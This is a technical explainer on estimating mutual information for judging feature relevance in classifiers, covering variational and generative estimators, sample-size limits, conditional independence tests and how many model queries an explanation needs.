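Variational estimators train a neural network to distinguish real pairs of X and Y from shuffled ones. MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, maximises the same lower bound on mutual information as MINERVA. The bound equals the mutual information when the network's function f is the logarithm of the density ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), which measures how much more often a pair occurs than it would if X and Y were independent.

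InfoNCE, also from 2018, works like a multiple-choice test. The network receives one value of X and K candidate values of Y, one of which belongs to the same record. It gives every candidate a score, and the estimate is

average of log [score of the right candidate / average score of all K candidates]

The right candidate's score is one of the K scores in the average, so the ratio cannot exceed K, and the estimate cannot exceed log K. With 128 candidates, the InfoNCE estimate is at most 7 bits.

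Generative estimators model the distributions themselves. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) describes one, MINDE, that is based on a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators. MINDE gradually adds noise to X and trains a network to remove it, both with and without Y as an additional input. If Y carries information about X, the network's two outputs differ. MINDE estimates the mutual information by adding up the squared differences over all noise levels.

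The last kind compares the log losses of two models, one trained on the features in S and the other on S plus the candidate feature Xi. The difference between their losses on new records estimates I(Xi;Y|S). L2X's bound also uses log loss, but compares it with the fixed entropy of the output. The difference between two losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound, since either model may be imperfect. With restricted models, it measures usable information, which would be zero for the light switches if the models were logistic.

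If the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 bit per record, this method's estimate from 1,000 new records has a standard error of 0.016 bit. That includes error from the choice of test records, but not from training.

### Why large amounts of information are hard to measure

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that MINE can be unreliable even with the best possible f. MINE has to average the density ratio over n shuffled pairs, and the variance of that average is at least

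(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information in nats. At 10 nats, a variance of 1 requires about 22,000 shuffled pairs. At 20 nats, it requires 485 million.

For example, suppose X and Y are both the number of the same customer, one of 1,024 equally likely values, so the mutual information is 10 bits. In a shuffled pair, the two numbers match once in 1,024 times. The density ratio is 1,024 for a match and 0 otherwise, so its true average over shuffled pairs is 1. But a batch of 128 shuffled pairs has an 88% chance of containing no match. The estimated average is then 0, and MINE's estimate, which subtracts the logarithm of that average, is infinite. Song and Ermon's own method, SMILE, limits how much a single pair can affect the average, which reduces the variance but introduces bias.

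Song and Ermon also propose three tests that do not require the true value. First, the estimate should be zero for independent variables. Second, processing the variables should not increase the estimate, and adding a processed copy should not change it. Third, the estimate for two independent copies of the same problem should be twice the estimate for one. On images, no estimator they considered passed all three. Generative estimators did poorly when there was little information, and variational estimators failed the third test when there was a lot. The second test is particularly relevant to feature scores, because an estimator that fails it could assign new information to a duplicated column.

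No other method can fully avoid the difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that turns N records into a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that, with 50 or more records, the bound is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, regardless of how much information there is. With 1,000 records, this is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. A million records raise it only to 47 bits.

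The proof uses the same calculation as the birthday paradox. If N records of a variable are all different, the variable could have infinitely many possible values or only a large multiple of N². In the second case, repeats would still be unlikely, and the entropy would be at most the logarithm of the number of values. A guaranteed lower bound on entropy has to be correct in both cases, so it cannot exceed the smaller entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to lower bounds on mutual information.

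McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof of a theorem about MINE. The theorem states that the number of records needed for an accurate estimate grows only polynomially, but the proof applied an inequality for variables with a limited range to the exponential of such a variable, whose range can be exponentially larger. They recommend estimating two entropies through log loss and subtracting one from the other. This method gives no guarantee, but it was more accurate than the variational bounds in their experiments with artificial data.

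### Few classes, many subsets

These limits matter less for explaining a classifier. A target with K classes has an entropy of at most log K, so no set of features can carry more than 1 bit about a yes/no decision or 3.3 bits about a choice among ten digits. Both are far below the 27-bit ceiling for 1,000 records. Variance is also a mild problem, because with the best possible f, the variance of MINE's average over n shuffled pairs is at most (K − 1)/n, which is 0.001 for a yes/no target and 1,000 pairs.

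Explanations are also hard to estimate because the conditional mutual information I(Xi;Y|S) is a difference between two amounts of information. If each estimate is off by 0.05 bit, a true contribution of 0.02 bit can disappear or look several times larger.

Searching over many subsets adds another source of error. PIDF, Hi-Fi and marginal contribution importance all look for the set S that makes a feature most informative. Suppose a feature is useless and an analyst tries 1,000 different yes/no features as S, using 1,000 records. For each S, the plug-in estimate is too high by 0.0014 bit on average. If the estimates were independent, the largest would average about 0.011 bit, more than seven times as much. Testing more subsets makes a useless feature appear more relevant, so these scores need to be compared with scores from repeating the whole search on shuffled data. Shapley values average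 over subsets instead, which reduces random errors but leaves any bias the estimates share.

### When neural estimates are reliable

Datasets of images and other high-dimensional data usually have too few records for nearest-neighbour methods. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, identify three conditions for a reliable neural estimate. The dependence between X and Y must come from a small number of underlying quantities, even if X and Y have many dimensions. The network must be flexible enough to represent those quantities. There must also be enough records to cover those quantities, but they need not cover every dimension of the data.

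Their main test used ten hidden variables that carried 4 bits of information. Fixed random networks turned these into X and Y with 500 dimensions each. As few as 256 records were enough for an accurate estimate. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden variables, InfoNCE recovered only part of the information from about 100,000 records, and with 500 it failed. For a simpler model with normal distributions, they calculate that the minimum number of records needed to detect any information grows roughly with the square of the number of hidden variables, divided by the information they carry.

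Training creates a further problem, because the estimate on the training data keeps rising as the network memorises those data. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training when the estimate on separate test data peaks, but they report the estimate on the training data, which is unusual in machine learning. They argue that the test value is typically too low, and their experiments support this, but they concede that no general proof exists without further assumptions.

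One way to check for bias is to divide the data into two, three and up to ten parts, and estimate the mutual information separately on each part. If the average estimate changes in a straight line as the parts get smaller, the line can be extended in the other direction to estimate the value for unlimited data. If it does not, the estimation is treated as having failed. This check is useful because most estimators give a number even when they are badly wrong. But a straight line does not guarantee a correct estimate, because a network that cannot represent the dependence may give a stable estimate that is too low at every sample size.

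They also tested the procedure on pairs of distorted handwritten digits. The images in each pair shared only the digit, so their true mutual information was about 3.3 bits. With 16,384 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. On 25-dimensional data in which a spiral transformation hid the dependence, the true value was 1.02 nats. Ordinary InfoNCE gave 0.70 nats, and the new procedure gave 0.97 ± 0.24.

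Colour photographs required more data. When the researchers trained the whole network from scratch, the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 pairs. When they started with a network already trained on photographs, the estimates settled quickly, at about 3 bits for ten classes and 4 bits for 100 classes. The maximum for 100 classes is 6.6 bits, but many of those classes look alike.

### No estimator wins everywhere

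Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour, variational and generative estimators on data for which they knew the true mutual information. Each kind was the most accurate in some tests. Nearest-neighbour methods did best with few dimensions and needed the least computation. Using more neighbours did not improve Kraskov and colleagues' method, whose average error on normally distributed data rose from 1.80 nats with one neighbour to 2.85 with 20.

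Generative estimators did best with many dimensions and high mutual information. With 64-dimensional variables and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE estimated about 100 nats on normally distributed data. Transforming each variable to a uniform distribution lowered the estimate to 50 nats, although the transformation does not change the true value. MINDE was also the least efficient estimator with small samples, where it tended to overestimate mutual information.

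For real images, they paired the images in ways that fixed the mutual information in advance. In one test, the two images showed the same digit. In another, the brightness of one depended on the brightness of the other. The last test used colour photographs of the same kind of object, after a network had reduced each one to 16 numbers. The table shows the errors in nats. NWJ is a variant of MINE, and a dash means the method did not finish in time.

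| Estimator | Same digit (true value 2.3) | Brightness (true value 5) | Reduced photographs (true value 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (Kraskov and colleagues) | – | – | 0.00 |
| MINE | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 3.49 | 0.02 |
| InfoNCE | – | – | 0.01 |
| MINDE | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.12 |

The first and last columns are closest to the problem of explaining a classifier, because the shared information is a class. In those columns, reducing the data first made more difference than the choice between most of the estimators. Foresti and colleagues report that variational estimators failed completely on the unreduced photographs. But no estimator can recover relevant information that the reduction removes.

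More data did not always help much either. In tests with one-dimensional variables and true mutual information of up to 10 nats, the average error of one version of InfoNCE fell from 3.07 nats with 100 records to 1.20 with 1,000, but only to 1.07 with 10,000.

Foresti and colleagues attribute some errors to the data rather than the estimator. If two normally distributed features are almost identical, a tiny error in their correlation has a large effect on their estimated mutual information. At a correlation of 0.999999, the mutual information is 6.56 nats, and rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic can change it noticeably. Rare events are also difficult because a few records may contain most of the information. If 0.1% of transactions are fraudulent, as in MINERVA's financial data, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no fraud. Every feature then has an estimated mutual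 information of zero.

### Deciding whether a feature is relevant at all

An estimate is almost never exactly zero, so it can't show by itself whether a feature is irrelevant. For plain mutual information, the analyst can use a permutation test, which shuffles the feature's values many times to remove any connection with the target. The test then checks whether the real estimate is larger than nearly all those from the shuffled data.

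A feature Xi is strongly relevant if I(Xi;Y | all other features) is above zero, so establishing strong relevance requires a test of conditional independence. If the other features have few combinations of values, the analyst can shuffle Xi among records with the same combination. This does not work when the other features are continuous, because no two records match.

Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2018 that this problem has no general solution. A valid test at the 5% level must raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. They showed that, for continuous variables, any such test detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, however many records it uses. This is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

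The reason is that a continuous number can encode extra information in its later digits. Suppose X and Y are dependent given Z, and we change Z from the twentieth decimal place onwards so that those digits record the value of X. The altered Z then determines X, so Y adds no information about X, and the two are independent given the altered Z. The data are practically the same as before, so a test that often detects the original dependence would also raise frequent false alarms on the altered data, and would therefore not be valid. Shah and Peters's proof makes this argument exact.

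A useful test therefore has to rule out such distributions by assumption. Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, assumes that regression can predict X and Y from Z accurately enough. It takes the errors of the two predictions, r_X and r_Y, multiplies them for each record, and calculates

√N × (average of r_X r_Y) / (standard deviation of r_X r_Y)

If X and Y are independent given Z, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. This approximation requires the product of the two mean squared prediction errors to shrink faster than 1/N. For example, each typical error can shrink faster than N^(−1/4), which many regression methods achieve for smooth relationships with few features.

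The test detects the suppressor in the noise-cancelling example. An X1 of +2 or −2 determines both X2 and Y, so the prediction errors are zero. When X1 is 0, the best prediction for both is 0, and X2 and Y are equal, so the product of the errors is 1. The product has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so 100 records give a result of about 10.

However, the test misses the light switches, whose positions A and B give the state L = A × B. Given B, the best prediction for both A and L is 0. The product of the errors is A × L = B, which averages zero, so the test finds no sign that A matters. (Both examples have few possible values, so an analyst could also shuffle within groups, and that would detect both features.)

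Candès and colleagues proposed another approach in 2018, which assumes that the analyst knows how X is distributed given the other features. The analyst draws artificial values of X from that distribution. By construction, these values carry no extra information about Y. If the real feature has a higher relevance score than at least 95% of the artificial ones, the result is significant. The false-alarm rate is correct for any sample size and any score, including one based on a neural network, though a better score detects more dependence. But the test needs the same conditional distribution as the conditional removal rule, and analysts rarely know it exactly.

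### How much a model query can reveal

An analyst explaining a model rather than the world can create new data by running the model on chosen inputs. LIME and Kernel SHAP hide different sets of features, record the outputs, and fit a simple formula to them. Large models take a lot of computation to run, which limits the number of queries.

The length of the explanation gives a minimum. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 relevant features among 1,000, so naming them takes

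log₂ C(1000, 10) ≈ 78 bits

if every choice is equally likely, where C(1000, 10) is the number of choices. If each query returned only "yes" or "no", nobody could be sure of identifying the right set with fewer than 78 queries. An explanation that also gives weights needs much more information. Stating one of 100 possible weights for each of 1,000 features takes about 6,600 bits.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat an explanation as a message the analyst receives through a noisy channel. Each query uses a mask, which lists the features to keep and those to replace with a baseline value. They assume the model's output is the sum of the kept features' weights plus random noise. If the sum and the noise are both normally distributed, the formula for noisy signals applies, and each output carries 2 bits about the weights when the sum has 15 times the variance of the noise.

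The capacity is the largest average information that one query can provide, over all ways of drawing masks at random. The rate is the number of bits in the explanation divided by the number of queries. The main theorem is that if the rate exceeds the capacity, the probability of a wrong explanation approaches 1 as the explanation and the number of queries grow together. This holds for every algorithm, regardless of computing power.

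For example, 20 queries with a capacity of 2 bits each provide at most 40 of the 78 bits. Fano's inequality already implies that any algorithm will name the wrong set at least 47% of the time. The theorem is stronger because it implies that failure becomes almost certain for larger problems with the same shortfall.

The proof is also meant to cover masks that depend on the explanation, but the bound fails for them because the masks could encode the answer, as a selector's choice of features can. This does not affect LIME or Kernel SHAP, since both draw their masks independently of the explanation.

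The noise assumption is a more serious limitation. Most models always give the same output for the same input, so the "noise" is mainly the difference between the model and the simple formula. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this difference as normally distributed noise and describe that as the worst case, which gives a lower bound on the capacity, but an impossibility result needs an upper bound. Without noise, a single query with all features present can identify every relevant one, for example if the first feature adds 1 to the output when it is relevant, the second adds 2, the third adds 4 and so on.

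According to a second theorem, an exhaustive search finds the right features if the rate is below the capacity, but this cannot be true in general when the effect sizes are unknown. Suppose one feature among 1,024 matters, so naming it takes 10 bits. Each answer shows whether the mask kept that feature and, if so, how large its effect is. Five queries can distinguish at most 32 groups of features. But with little noise, a single answer carries more than 2 bits because it also reveals the effect size, so five queries would appear to be enough. The information about size doesn't help name the feature, and later answers mostly repeat it.

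The experiments began with 12 features, of which two mattered. Karakaya and Ercetin compared an exhaustive search through all 66 pairs with the lasso, which stands in for LIME, and with ordinary regression, which stands in for Kernel SHAP. They also estimated how many queries it takes for the model's answers to provide the 6 bits of information needed to identify a pair. The exhaustive search began to succeed at about that number. The lasso needed more queries, and ordinary regression needed the most. So when an explanation is unstable, a better algorithm may sometimes help as much as more queries.

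Karakaya and Ercetin also varied the number of regions in a photograph of an astronaut. The "model" summed the brightness of the face and added some noise. With 300 queries, the explanations matched the face well when there were far fewer than 150 regions. They got worse as the number approached 300, and eventually had almost no correlation with the right answer. The researchers see this as evidence of the channel's limit, but their method was a form of linear regression, which has too little data to determine all the weights once there are more regions than queries. The test therefore does not show that a better algorithm would also have failed.

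A later test with the lasso estimated the information in the answers directly. The explanations became much worse once identifying the regions required more bits than the answers provided, which is better evidence for the theory.

A further experiment removed the noise and added interactions between features. When the interactions were strong enough, both the lasso and a dense regression kept making errors even as the individual effects grew stronger. A formula that gives each feature a separate weight cannot represent an interaction, so this error comes from the type of explanation. An explanation that included pairs of features could represent interactions, but would need more queries. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features, and naming ten pairs takes about 167 bits, compared with 78 for ten single features.

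Grouping features has the opposite effect. If an analyst divides the 1,000 features into 50 groups of 20 and looks for three relevant groups, identifying them takes only 14 bits. However, the explanation then doesn't identify which of the 20 features in a group the model used.
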